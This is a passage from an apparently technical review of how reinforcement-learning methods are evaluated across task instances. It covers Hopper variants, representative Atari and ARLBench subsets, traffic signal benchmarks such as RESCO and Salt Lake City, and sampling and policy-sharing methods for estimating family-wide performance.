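Methods can rank differently in two environments that share a name and a purpose. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) studies Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. Researchers commonly use either the OpenAI Gym version or the DeepMind Control version, which run on the same physics simulator. The Gym version ends the episode when the robot falls. The DeepMind version gives the robot an extra joint, limits the reward at each step to between 0 and 1, and lets the episode continue after a fall, with no reward while the robot is down.

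Voelcker and colleagues ran three reward-based algorithms 30 times on each version. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model that predicts what the robot's actions will do. On the Gym version, MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC. On the DeepMind version, SAC struggled, and MBPO and ALM earned no reward. Learning a model therefore appears helpful, or at least harmless, on the Gym version but harmful on the DeepMind version.

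The most obvious explanation for the difference is that the Gym version ends an episode after a fall, so the researchers removed that rule and changed nothing else. MBPO got worse, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before, so the rule explains at most part of the difference. TD-MPC2, another algorithm that learns a model, does well on the DeepMind version, so not all such algorithms fail there.

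A fourth algorithm, DIAYN, is trained without reward to produce varied behaviours that a second program can tell apart. In the original demonstration, which used the Gym version, it learned several ways of moving. In the DeepMind version, where falling does not end the episode, the robot learned to hold a different still pose for each "skill". This satisfies DIAYN's objective because the poses are easy to tell apart. The movements in the original demonstration therefore seem to have depended on the environment as well as the algorithm.

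All four algorithms were first published with results on the Gym version, and Voelcker and colleagues mostly kept the original settings. Moderate retuning did not fix the poor performance of MBPO or ALM. We would expect these results from environment overfitting, but the experiment cannot prove it. The DeepMind version may simply be harder, and the researchers did not test algorithms developed on that version in Gym.

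It is also debatable whether these are two instances of one task. The extra joint gives them different states and actions, so they do not fit the formal definition of a task family. Voelcker and colleagues accept that the versions differ, but argue that the differences should not matter this much if researchers treat a result on "Hopper" as evidence about legged robots in general. They contrast this with ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark on which rankings have held up across test sets. Their experiment covers only one robot, so it does not show how common such reversals are.

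### Subsets chosen to represent a larger set

A small test can be informative if it is well chosen. Aitchison and colleagues collected published Atari scores for 62 algorithms and looked for the few games that best predicted an algorithm's median score on the full set. They tried every eligible group of five games. For each group, they fitted a weighted sum of the scores, on a logarithmic scale, and checked its predictions on algorithms left out of the fitting. They then compared the best group, Atari-5, with smaller and larger selections and with the seven games from the DQN paper, using R², the share of the variation between algorithms that a selection accounts for.

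| Games | R² | Typical error in the median |
|---|---|---|
| Seven games from the DQN paper | 0.756 | 38.9% |
| Name This Game alone | 0.864 | 27.4% |
| Atari-5 | 0.984 | 10.4% |
| Atari-10 | 0.992 | 7.2% |

One well-chosen game predicted the full result better than the seven usual ones. Pong appears in all three early selections mentioned above, yet on its own it has almost no predictive power, probably because most algorithms easily reach its maximum score.

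Aitchison and colleagues then tried Atari-5 on a later paper that compared four algorithms. It underestimated their median scores by 18.9% on average, but the average error was 6.7% when scores were measured relative to the best algorithm. Two of the four swapped places in the ranking, but the paper's main conclusion would have been the same. The five games poorly predicted results on games that require long exploration before any reward, so the researchers recommend testing on those separately. They also provide a different set of three games for tuning, so that designers do not tune their algorithms on the test games.

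Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) used a similar method in *ARLBench* to find a way to compare, with less computation, programs that automatically tune a learning algorithm's settings. They trained three algorithms with 256 combinations of settings each, ten times per environment, and ranked the combinations in every environment. They then searched for the subset of environments that best predicted each combination's average rank across all of them. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, which is 1 when the order is the same.

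| Algorithm | Full set | Subset | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 21 environments | 5 | 0.95 |
| DQN | 13 environments | 5 | 0.92 |
| SAC | 8 environments | 4 | 0.94 |

These high correlations do not contradict the findings of Omi and colleagues. Becktepe and colleagues ranked settings of the same algorithm, many of which performed badly and were easy to tell from the good ones. Omi and colleagues tested which of ten tuned algorithms would come first, and the leaders were often close. They also used random subsets, while Becktepe and colleagues searched for the best subset. Some of the correlation is automatic because each subset's scores are part of the full average, and for SAC they make up half of it.

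To know that a subset of environments is representative and not just convenient, researchers must check it against the full set, which requires results from the full set. Aitchison and colleagues could reuse published scores, and their search took about an hour. Becktepe and colleagues had to generate their own data, which took 32,588 GPU hours. This work is worthwhile only if many later researchers use the subset and their methods resemble the ones in the original data. Aitchison and colleagues warn that changes to the games, such as a longer time limit, could make their predictions less accurate.

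A subset that represents a suite perfectly can still be a poor guide to real use. Becktepe and colleagues chose their full set by hand from environments popular with researchers, and its only Atari games were the Atari-5. They acknowledge that no benchmark can capture the full range of real tasks. They tested their predictions on settings left out of the fitting, but not on environments outside the set.

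If a subset's ranking has a correlation of 0.95 with the full suite's ranking, and the suite's ranking has a correlation of 0.5 with the ranking in deployment, the subset's correlation with deployment could be anywhere between about 0.20 and 0.75. Making the subset match the suite more closely would narrow that range around 0.5, but would not improve the suite's correlation with deployment.

The same search could work for a real task if it aimed to predict performance in deployment. A traffic department could simulate several signal control methods at all its intersections, weight the results by the deployment distribution, and look for the few intersections that best predict the weighted score. It could then test later methods at only those few, as long as traffic and road layouts stayed much the same. But it would have to run one full evaluation across all the intersections before it could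 reduce its testing.

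## Controlled comparisons of a few instances with the whole family

Jayawardana and colleagues carried out full evaluations of this kind for traffic signals and some standard control exercises, and compared the results with the scores that the same methods get on a single instance. They use the term "task underspecification" for the problem that arises when a researcher names a task, such as traffic signal control, without specifying which of its many instances the test will cover, and then treats a score on one instance as a result about the whole task. They expected this to cause large errors, because the choice of instance is often arbitrary and learning methods are sensitive to it.

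All their experiments train a separate policy for each instance and do not test whether a single policy generalises across instances. A low score therefore means that the algorithm failed to learn a good policy on that instance.

### Five instances of three small tasks

The first experiments used three simulated tasks, each with five instances. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum upright. In Quad, it flies a two-dimensional quadcopter through an obstacle course, and in Swimmer, it propels a three-link robot through a thick fluid. The simplest pendulum had a mass and length of 1, the most extreme had a mass of 3 and a length of 10, and a "generic" one had the average mass and length of the other four. The Quad instances differed in the length of the obstacles, and the Swimmer instances in the size of the robot's segments. The researchers checked that every instance could be solved.

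They trained three standard algorithms, PPO, TRPO and TD3, on every instance. Each algorithm's score varied widely between instances of the same task, and so did the gap between algorithms. In the Quad task, the score is the share of the course that the quadcopter completes before it crashes or reaches the goal. PPO and TRPO did equally well on the simplest course, but on another PPO scored about 0.75 higher than TRPO, out of a maximum of 1.

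Training failed altogether on some instances. PPO kept crashing into the same obstacle on two of the five Quad courses, and it never reached the goal with one of the pendulums and one of the swimmers. The published training curves leave out some failures, because the researchers plotted only the successful runs for instances where some runs succeeded and others failed.

### Families of 120 to 576 instances

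The researchers built three larger families because five hand-picked instances cannot show how a method performs across a family. Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, had 576 instances, one for each combination of four pole lengths, four cart masses, four pole masses, three force strengths and three levels of gravity. Pendulum had 180 instances, and half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, had 120. The researchers weighted every instance equally and compared the ranking of four algorithms across each family with their ranking on the default instance in the benchmark software.

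| Task | Instances | Default instance | Whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 576 | Four-way tie | PPO, TRPO, DQN, ARS |
| Pendulum | 180 | TRPO first | SAC first |
| Half-cheetah | 120 | SAC, TRPO, PPO, TD3 | SAC, TRPO, TD3, PPO |

Only the pendulum family produced a different winner. On cartpole, all four algorithms got the maximum score of 1.0 on the default instance, so that test was too easy to rank them. Across the family, PPO fully solved 61% of the instances and TRPO 56%, and all the algorithms struggled with nearly 17%. Some of those 17% may be impossible to solve, because pole lengths vary a hundredfold and gravity ranges from about 1% to 200% of the Earth's. The paper describes a check for solvability only in the smaller experiments. Impossible instances would lower every algorithm's average without changing their order.

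Nobody has a deployment distribution for cartpole, so equal weights are as arbitrary as any others. Jayawardana and colleagues repeated the ranking in their appendix with five randomly generated sets of weights. PPO came first under one set and last under another. Small random changes to 576 weights would mostly cancel out, so these sets probably put much of their weight on relatively few instances. The choice of weights can therefore reverse a ranking, but the test doesn't measure how often realistic weights would do so.

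The appendix also covers the usual way of testing general-purpose algorithms, with one instance from each of several tasks. The researchers ranked four algorithms on every combination of one pendulum, one half-cheetah and one mountain car from the task families.

| Algorithm | Rank on the default instances | Combinations where it ranked first | Combinations where it ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
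| SAC | 1 | 42.56% | 9.85% |
| TRPO | 2 | 26.23% | 18.33% |
| PPO | 3 | 18.75% | 23.97% |
| TD3 | 4 | 12.46% | 47.85% |

SAC won on the default instances but lost in 57% of the combinations, so a researcher who picked a different pendulum, cheetah and car would more often than not have recommended another algorithm. The defaults still look like a fair choice here, since they rank the algorithms in the same order as their shares of first places.

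### The RESCO traffic benchmark

The traffic study used controllers from RESCO, a benchmark that Ault and Sharon (2021) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*. They built it because earlier researchers had tested on custom scenarios, often tailored to their own algorithms. RESCO runs on SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, and takes its roads and traffic from established models of two German cities, Cologne and Ingolstadt. It has three tasks for each city: a single intersection, a corridor and a congested downtown region.

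Ault and Sharon first reproduced the conditions of earlier papers. On an artificial grid of avenues, FMA2C, which puts managing agents in charge of groups of intersections, did 44% better than IDQN, which gives each intersection its own independent DQN agent. But IDQN had the lower delay on all six German tasks, where every controller kept the same settings throughout.

The two single intersections also disagreed about IPPO, which is similar to IDQN but trains with PPO. These are the average delays in seconds:

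| Controller | Ingolstadt | Cologne |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 19.85 | 55.07 |
| IDQN | 21.48 | 26.05 |
| FMA2C | 25.36 | 30.12 |
| MPLight | 28.31 | 28.74 |

IPPO had the lowest delay of the four in Ingolstadt and by far the highest in Cologne. These figures come from each controller's best training episode, which makes unstable methods look better than they are. In the Ingolstadt region, for example, MPLight's delay was 78 seconds in its best episode but above 200 by the end of training. Over the last ten episodes of training, IDQN did best on five of the six tasks.

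### Six controllers in Salt Lake City

Jayawardana and colleagues compared four learned controllers from RESCO (IDQN, IPPO, MPLight and a version of MPLight with more sensor data) with two controllers that do not learn. One was a carefully tuned fixed-time plan. The other was max-pressure control, which gives the green light to the movements with the greatest pressure. Pressure is the difference between the queue waiting to enter the intersection and the queue on the road beyond it.

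The family consisted of intersections in Salt Lake City, Utah. The researchers used OpenStreetMap and the state's traffic data to describe each one by its speed limit, lane length, traffic inflow, and numbers of lanes, left-turn lanes, and right-turn lanes. The main text gives a count of 164 unique intersections and the appendix gives 345, possibly because many real intersections share a description, but the paper does not explain the difference. The researchers weighted each intersection by how often it occurs in the area and scored it by the average delay per vehicle relative to an untuned fixed-time plan, so lower is better.

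The researchers reran the controllers on RESCO's Ingolstadt intersection to get the single-instance score. IPPO scored 0.84 there, or 16% less delay than the untuned plan. Across Salt Lake City it scored 1.7, or 70% more delay, and came last of the six controllers. The tuned fixed-time plan and max-pressure control both beat all four learned controllers.

An average of 1.7 could mean that IPPO was mediocre everywhere or that it failed badly at some intersections. For example, scores of 0.84 at four-fifths of the intersections and 5.1 at the rest would give the same average. The scores of all the learned controllers varied greatly between intersections, more than those of the other two, so occasional severe failures probably explain at least part of the gap. If so, a traffic department could use a learned controller where it works and a fixed-time plan elsewhere, as in the earlier example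 of a city with three types of intersection.

IPPO's fall is partly due to the choice of Ingolstadt as the single instance. IPPO would already have looked like the worst of the learned controllers if RESCO's Cologne intersection had been used instead. The Ingolstadt intersection is also outside the Salt Lake City family, so the comparison changes the city and the source of the traffic data as well as the number of intersections. The variation within Salt Lake City does not have this problem, and it is enough to show that one of the city's intersections would be a poor guide to the others.

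### Possible causes

Jayawardana and colleagues draw on the small tasks to suggest two reasons why an algorithm can succeed on one instance and fail on another. One is that instances differ in difficulty. When the gap between obstacles in Quad is narrow, the quadcopter needs a more exact sequence of actions to get through, and an agent learning by trial and error is less likely to find that sequence.

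The other is that designers tune the reward to one instance. The standard pendulum reward penalises the agent for using high torque. Gravity exerts thirty times as much torque on a pendulum with three times the mass and ten times the length, so a penalty that suits the default pendulum may discourage the agent from swinging the larger one at all. The researchers did not test this by changing the penalty. *LightSim* (2026), which presents a fast traffic simulator, shows that the reward can matter a great deal. Agents trained to reduce pressure ended up with a queue penalty of 16,762, compared with 25,099 for agents trained directly on queues and 41,435 for agents trained on throughput. A proper test would repeat this comparison on many intersections to see whether the best reward changes.

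Later work from the same group suggests that training often fails to find a good policy even when one exists. Cho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks including the control of vehicle speeds near traffic lights. They compared training separately on each instance with an "oracle" that uses the performance of every trained policy on every instance to assign each instance the best one. The oracle did better, so on some instances a policy trained on another instance must have outperformed the one trained on that instance.

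No one has an oracle in practice, so Cho and colleagues developed a way to choose a few instances for training and share the resulting policies among the rest. They assume that a policy loses performance steadily as the context changes. If π is the policy trained on context x, its predicted score on another context x′ is

J(π, x′) = J(π, x) − θ|x − x′|,

where J(π, x) is its score on x and θ is the loss for each unit of difference. The method estimates how well training would go on each untried instance and picks the one that should add most to performance across the family. It needed up to 43 times less training experience than training on every instance separately or training one policy for all of them. If a similar approach worked for signals, a city could replace a failed controller with one trained for a similar intersection, and the per-instance scores from Salt Lake City would understate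 what the learned methods can achieve.

Unequal tuning is another possible cause. Ault and Sharon had mostly left IDQN and IPPO on a software library's default settings, some meant for Atari games. Jayawardana and colleagues describe no retuning for individual intersections, and they treat the effort of tuning as a separate issue. They did tune the fixed-time plan's timings, which they say is easy on an ordinary computer. Better settings might have helped the learned controllers, but finding them for 164 intersections would take a lot of work, and a traffic department would have to do the same work. Unequal tuning is also a weaker explanation for the success of max-pressure control, which follows a simple rule.

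### How far the traffic result extends

The study covers one city in one simulator. Its traffic levels come from annual averages, so it provides little information about rush hours. The appendix gives a mean inflow of 73.5 vehicles an hour and a standard deviation of 774. Unless one of these figures is a misprint, a few very busy intersections carry most of the traffic. Weighting intersections by how often they occur would then give little weight to the places where most drivers wait, and a city that wanted to reduce total delay would need different weights. None of the six controllers was the detector-based kind that many cities use.

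Jayawardana and colleagues warn readers not to take the result as evidence against reinforcement learning for traffic signals. They present it only as evidence that testing on single instances is unreliable, and they call for more research on the benefits of learned controllers.

Several later studies found that learned controllers do better than conventional ones, but none of these repeats the Salt Lake City experiment. At the single intersection that Kwesiga and colleagues simulated, the learned controller cut delay by 11% to 31%, depending on the traffic movement, compared with an optimised detector-based controller. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 46.3% less delay than fixed-time control and 34.4% less than detector-based control, averaged over five runs at medium traffic. On *LightSim*'s single-intersection scenario,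 DQN had an average penalty of 5.23 per step, compared with 13.94 for fixed-time control and 24.60 for max-pressure. These studies tested selected instances, so they can't show how the same controllers would do across a city.

*Learning Traffic Signal Control via Genetic Programming* (2024) conflicts most directly with the Salt Lake City results. It tested controllers ten times on each of six instances, and MPLight beat max-pressure control, which beat fixed-time control. In Salt Lake City, MPLight lost to both. The 2024 study used different roads and a different simulator, CityFlow, which Ault and Sharon had criticised as less carefully calibrated than SUMO. Any of these differences, or the tuning of the fixed-time plan, could explain the reversal.

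Other studies agree that the best controller depends on the location. *Evaluation of Traffic Signals for Daily Traffic Pattern* (2025) compared three methods at six intersections. A method that adjusts its timings to traffic did best at three, and a static plan did best at two. Reinforcement learning, trained on only one hour of traffic counts, did best at the second busiest intersection. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, found that no learned method was best on every measure of robustness and that results varied with the road layout. In large, irregular networks with blocked lanes, hierarchical coordination tended to be more stable than independent controllers. Ault and Sharon had concluded the opposite from their German scenarios, which had no such incidents.

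Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *CityLight*, wrote that no city had yet deployed any of the learned methods that beat conventional control in experiments. They blamed test scenarios with intersections that are too similar and road networks that are too simple. Version 2.0 of Pi-Star-Lab's *Reinforcement Signal Control (RESCO) Benchmark* now allows a better test of the Salt Lake City result, because it includes scenarios from the city with a full year of recorded traffic.

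### Earlier tests of a single policy

Two older studies also compared results on a default instance with results under other conditions, but they froze each policy before testing it. Their scores are mainly of historical interest because the algorithms they tested date from 2015 to 2018.

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used six simulated control tasks, including cartpole and half-cheetah. Each had a default version, a version that drew properties such as mass and length at random from a range around the default, and an extreme version that drew them from outside that range. They trained agents on each version, tested them on all three, and measured how often the agents reached a set goal, such as walking 20 metres.

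The study compared two ordinary algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two methods designed to generalise, EPOpt and RL², which both run on top of an ordinary algorithm. EPOpt concentrates training on the instances where the policy does worst, and RL² uses memory to adapt to the current instance. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks, using the better network design for each method. "Similar" means that the agent trained and tested on the random version. "Different" combines the three pairings in which the test conditions were more varied or more extreme than the training conditions.

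| Method | Default | Similar | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1%* | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8% | 46.3% | 33.5% |

*A2C reached 81.3% on the default version with the other network design, but did worse in the other two columns.

A2C and PPO performed equally well on the default version, but A2C did much better under different conditions. EPOpt with PPO had the best results in the first two columns but not the third, and EPOpt with A2C hardly learned at all. Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary algorithms usually generalised better than the specialised ones. They chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one, which partly explains the size of the drop. They also noticed that training on varied instances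 sometimes produced a better policy even for the default instance. This fits Cho and colleagues' later finding that training on an instance does not always produce the best policy for it.

In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) tested whether the algorithm with the best training score is also the most robust. They trained policies on five simulated robot tasks, then added noise to the observations, the actions or the physics, or changed fixed properties such as mass and friction. Across seven variants of PPO, they calculated the correlation between training score and performance under each type of change. Of the 20 correlations, 18 were negative, and the strongest was −0.946, so the variant with the best training score was often one of the least robust.

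This evidence is weaker than it looks because, with only seven variants, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual level, and only three of the 20 are. Zhao and colleagues had also included several variants because they might generalise better, for instance by using a smaller network, and such changes can lower the training score. Training under varied conditions was not a reliable remedy either. For a simulated walking robot, training with noisy actions raised the score under the same level of noise from 2,096 to 3,044, but training with varied masses, friction, wind and gravity brought no clear benefit when those properties changed in the test.

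## Estimating performance on a large family from a sample

Training four learned controllers once at each of Salt Lake City's 164 intersections, as a full comparison requires, takes 656 runs. Many researchers could not run the full comparison for a bigger city or with a slower simulator. Jayawardana and colleagues describe the problem using M, the number of instances in the family, and N, the number of policies a researcher can train. When M is much larger than N, the researcher has to estimate the family's score from a sample.

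The quantity to estimate is the weighted mean Σ pᵢsᵢ, as in the example of the city with three types of intersection. Jayawardana and colleagues assume that the researcher already knows every weight pᵢ, so only the scores sᵢ have to be measured. They want the sample to contain the instances with the largest pᵢsᵢ, which contribute most to the total, but nobody can identify these without training on them first.

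### Three ways to draw the sample

Jayawardana and colleagues compared three methods that use only the weights and the contexts:

- **Sampling with replacement** draws N instances at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and averages the scores. The same instance can come up more than once.
- **Sampling without replacement** draws in the same way but never picks an instance twice. It then weights each score by pᵢ, rescaled so that the weights in the sample add up to 1.
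- **Clustering** uses k-means, an algorithm that sorts the instances into N groups with similar contexts. The researcher trains on the real instance nearest the centre of each group and gives its score the total weight of the group.

Every instance already had a score, so each estimate could be checked against the true value. For traffic signals, clustering generally came closest and varied least between repetitions. It was reasonably accurate once the budget reached half the family, or 82 of the 164 intersections. Sampling without replacement was often inaccurate for traffic signals, but it did well on the cartpole, pendulum and half-cheetah families. Sampling with replacement had high variance throughout.

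The weights probably explain why sampling without replacement did worse on traffic. A common instance is more likely to enter the sample, and its score then also gets a larger weight, so its frequency counts twice. In the three-type city, method A's true mean is 0.98. Drawing two of the three types this way gives an average estimate of 0.91, because the rare type, where A does badly, gets too little weight. Every instance in the control families had the same weight, so the error could not arise there. A researcher can largely avoid this error by drawing instances with equal probability and applying the weights afterwards.

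A further experiment fits this explanation. Jayawardana and colleagues counted an intersection as a failure if vehicles waited more than 20 seconds on average, and then varied the weight given to failures. Sampling without replacement tended to make controllers look too good when failures were rare and too bad when they were common. Clustering did best in both cases, but only with budgets above half the family. They recommend clustering in general, but suggest sampling with replacement when many parameters describe each instance, because k-means works poorly on such data.

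Clustering picks a "generic" instance for each group, so the problem with generic instances returns on a smaller scale. K-means also leaves out the scores, so two intersections with similar features can share a group even if training succeeds at one and fails at the other. The method provides no margin of error, though a researcher could get one by drawing two or more instances at random from each group.

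Training on half of a family of 2,000 intersections would still take 1,000 training runs for every method. A smaller fraction can be enough for a large family, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size and on how much the scores vary, and hardly at all on the size of the family. If normalised delays have a standard deviation of 1, a random sample of 100 instances gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.2, whether the family has 2,000 members or 200,000. That is enough to distinguish IPPO's 1.7 in Salt Lake City from a controller that matches the baseline, but not to separate methods at 0.98 and 0.90. Halving the margin takes four times as many instances. Testing all the methods on the same instances also helps, because an intersection that is hard for every method then has less effect on the differences between their scores.

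### Repeated runs or more instances

Jayawardana and colleagues trained once per instance in these estimates. With r runs per instance, a budget of N training runs covers only N/r instances. Tanaka and Mahmood show that a single run can be a poor guide to performance. They ran each of four algorithms 100 times per task and measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a share of the possible range of scores. The table gives averages over 21 simulated control tasks on which each algorithm's better runs reached at least a modest score.

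| Algorithm | Gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs |
|---|---|
| PPO | 29.3% |
| SAC | 19.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | 18.2% |
| TD-MPC | 12.0% |

In the tests of ordinary supervised learning, the gap never exceeded 5%. On a task where a simulated walker has to stand up, PPO's runs scored from about 200 to 900 points out of 1,000.

It might seem to follow that researchers should always repeat their runs. For estimating the mean across a family, the opposite is true. Suppose that scores vary between instances with standard deviation b and between runs on the same instance with standard deviation w. With m randomly chosen instances and r runs on each, the variance of the estimated mean is

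b²/m + w²/(mr).

The budget fixes the total number of runs, mr, so the second term stays the same however the researcher divides them. The first term shrinks as m grows, so it is best to use as many instances as possible and run each one once. With b = 0.5, w = 0.3 and a budget of 100 runs, the standard error is 0.06 for 100 instances with one run each and 0.12 for 20 instances with five runs each.

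Campelo and Wanner (2020) discuss an approach by Birattari that also aims to estimate mean performance accurately across a class of problems. They object that it gives "very little information" about how an algorithm behaves on each instance and does not address how large a sample must be to detect a difference between algorithms.

Suppose a method for training traffic-signal controllers is run once at each of 100 sampled intersections and fails at 30. The method may be unable to learn those 30 intersections, or every intersection may have a 30% chance of a bad run. The mean is about the same in both cases, and one run per intersection doesn't show which is true. In the first case, retraining would be useless. In the second, a city could train three times at each intersection and keep the best controller, and all three runs would fail at only 2.7% of intersections.

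Single runs also distort the tail average, because the worst tenth of the observed scores will include unlucky runs as well as hard instances. This makes the hard instances look worse than they are. A sensible compromise is to train once on most of the sample and several times on a small random part of it, including some instances where training succeeded. The repeats show how much of the variation comes from chance, but they don't give a precise estimate of how bad the worst runs are. Tanaka and Mahmood warn that the accuracy of their percentiles depends on the number of runs, which limits their use when only a few runs are feasible.

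### Rare conditions

A random sample can estimate a mean fairly well and still miss a condition that matters. Suppose an evaluator makes 300 independent draws from the deployment distribution and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when f is about 1%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. After n draws without a failure, the 95% bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 draws.

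How much computation those draws take depends on the claim being tested. Testing a learning method that trains separately on each instance takes a new training run per draw, and 3,000 runs would far exceed most budgets, whereas testing one finished policy takes only a simulated episode per draw. In both cases the draws must cover the whole deployment distribution, so 300 mornings at one intersection do not give a bound for a city.

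A condition that occurs 0.1% of the time, such as a severe accident next to the junction, will be absent from 74% of samples of 300. Evaluators can deal with this by importance sampling, which means drawing the rare condition more often than it occurs and reducing its weight to compensate. If pᵢ is the real frequency of instance i and qᵢ is the probability of drawing it, the estimate from n draws is

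(1/n) Σ sᵢ pᵢ/qᵢ.

Suppose the evaluator draws the condition that occurs 0.1% of the time in 20% of the samples. Each result from that condition gets a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, while each ordinary result gets 0.999/0.8, or about 1.25. In 1,000 draws, about 200 will be of the rare condition. If the policy fails in 100 of those and in none of the others, the estimated overall failure rate is 100 × 0.005/1,000, or 0.05%. With ordinary sampling, 1,000 draws would contain no failures about 61% of the time. Importance sampling makes the standard error about 15 times smaller here, and ordinary sampling would need more than 200 times as many draws to match it.

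The method works only if the evaluator knows how often the rare condition occurs. If an accident blocks the junction 0.5% of the time instead of 0.1%, the estimate above is too low by a factor of five. An instance with qᵢ = 0 never appears in the sample, so the estimate misses any failure on it. An instance that the evaluator draws much less often than it occurs gets a very large weight, so a single result can change the estimate substantially.

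If scores are never negative, the best choice in theory is to make qᵢ proportional to pᵢsᵢ. Researchers cannot know this contribution before they train, but experts can make a reasonable guess. Jayawardana and colleagues suggest that intersections with short approach lanes and heavy traffic are more likely to cause failures, so an evaluator could oversample those. When nobody can guess where the failures are, evaluators need a directed search, which can find failures but does not by itself show how common they are.

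### Training on a few instances and sharing the policies

Another way to reduce the cost is to train fewer policies and share them, as Cho and colleagues do with the method introduced in the previous section, Model-Based Transfer Learning. The resulting score describes a set of shared policies, so it belongs somewhere between per-instance training and single-policy generalisation. For a family that varies in one parameter, such as traffic inflow, the method works like this:

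1. Divide the range of the parameter into a list of target instances, such as 50 levels of inflow.
2. Train a policy on one instance. For the next few, pick the instances with the worst performance so far.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the training scores. This is a statistical model that predicts how well training would go on each untried instance and how uncertain each prediction is.
4. For each untried instance, predict how its policy would score on every target, assuming a steady loss as the context changes.
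5. Work out how much that policy would improve on the best existing one for each target, count any loss as zero, and average over the whole range.
6. Train on the instance with the largest expected improvement, then return to step 3 until the budget runs out.
7. Run all the trained policies on all the targets, keep the best score for each target, and average these scores.

In symbols, steps 4 and 5 calculate the average over all targets x′ of

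max(0, μ(x) + √β σ(x) − θ|x − x′| − B(x′)).

Here μ(x) is the predicted training score on instance x, σ(x) is its uncertainty, θ is the loss per unit of difference in context, and B(x′) is the best score expected from existing policies on x′. The term √β σ(x) adds a bonus for uncertain instances so that the method explores the range.

For example, suppose there are six levels of inflow, and a policy's score drops by 0.1 for each level away from the one it was trained on. An existing policy, trained on level 2, scores 0.9 there, so its predicted scores on the six levels are 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. If training on any level would give a score of 0.9 there, and we ignore uncertainty, training on level 5 would add 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 on the last three levels, or 0.7 in total. Training on level 4 or level 6 would add only 0.6, so the method picks level 5.

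Cho and colleagues tested the method on ten traffic families of 40 or 50 instances and twelve control families of 100 instances. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Approach | Policies trained | Traffic | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each instance | 40 to 100 | 0.678 | 0.809 |
| One policy trained on all instances | 1 | 0.606 | 0.696 |
| Shared policies, random training instances | 15 | 0.759 | 0.890 |
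| Model-Based Transfer Learning | 15 | 0.767 | 0.900 |
| Oracle | All | 0.785 | 0.930 |

Fifteen shared policies beat a separate policy for each instance. Most of the gain came from sharing policies rather than from how the training instances were chosen, since picking them at random achieved about nine-tenths of it. The 43-fold reduction in training mentioned earlier comes from half-cheetah, where two or three policies were enough to match the better of the first two approaches in the table.

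For traffic signals, the gain was almost entirely a reduction in training. The method's scores were within 0.01 of those from separate training, and it needed about 2 to 15 policies to match the better of the same two approaches, depending on whether inflow, speed limit or road length varied. These tests changed one property at a time, while the Salt Lake City intersections differ in six.

The assumption of a steady loss also holds only roughly. Cho and colleagues calculated the correlation between predicted and actual losses. It was between 0.3 and 0.5 for many of their families, above 0.6 for some of those about controlling vehicle speeds near traffic lights, and close to 0 for some versions of half-cheetah. The method still did well on half-cheetah, probably because almost any choice of training instances works there; even random choices scored above 0.9.

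Zhou, Cho and Wu (2026), in *Structure Detection for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to families that vary in three parameters. They split the score of a policy trained on x and tested on y into four parts:

J(πₓ, y) = f(x) + g(y) + h(x, y) + C,

where f is the quality of the policy, g reflects the difficulty of the target, h is the effect of the difference between x and y, and C is a constant. In some families, f hardly varies and h falls steadily with distance. They call this a "mountain" structure, because each policy's score slopes down on every side of the instance it trained on. Choosing training instances then becomes a clustering problem: place each new one so that the targets are as close as possible to their nearest training instance.

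Before each choice, their program checks for two signs of a mountain: the quality of the trained policies varies less than the effect of distance, and for most parameters the scores change in the same direction on both sides of the training instance. If the program finds both signs, it uses clustering. Otherwise, it uses the Gaussian process. The table shows results on four families, with 12 trained policies for the first two and 50 for the others.

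| Family | Random choice | Gaussian process | Clustering | Switching between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| BipedalWalker (a walking robot) | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.832 | 0.826 |
| IntersectionZoo | 0.529 | 0.584 | 0.488 | 0.568 |
| CyclesGym (crop management) | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.221 | 0.220 |

The switching method never beat the better of the other two, but it avoided the worst mistakes. On IntersectionZoo, clustering alone did worse than random choice. Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of 12.49% over the Gaussian process. This is a change from 0.168 to 0.293 on a scale where random choice scores 0 and an oracle scores 1, so more than two-thirds of the gap between random choice and the oracle remained. On CartPole, a single policy trained on all the instances scored 0.997, higher than any of these methods.

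Both versions save training runs but still require testing on every target instance. Predictions with a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 cannot replace running the policies at an intersection to find out which one works best there. The extended version of *Structure Detection for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) specifies 100 episodes for each pairing of a policy and a target, so testing 12 policies on CartPole's 900 instances would take 1.08 million episodes. Simulating a CartPole episode takes little compute, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the tests can take substantial resources when the family is very large or a policy is demanding to run.

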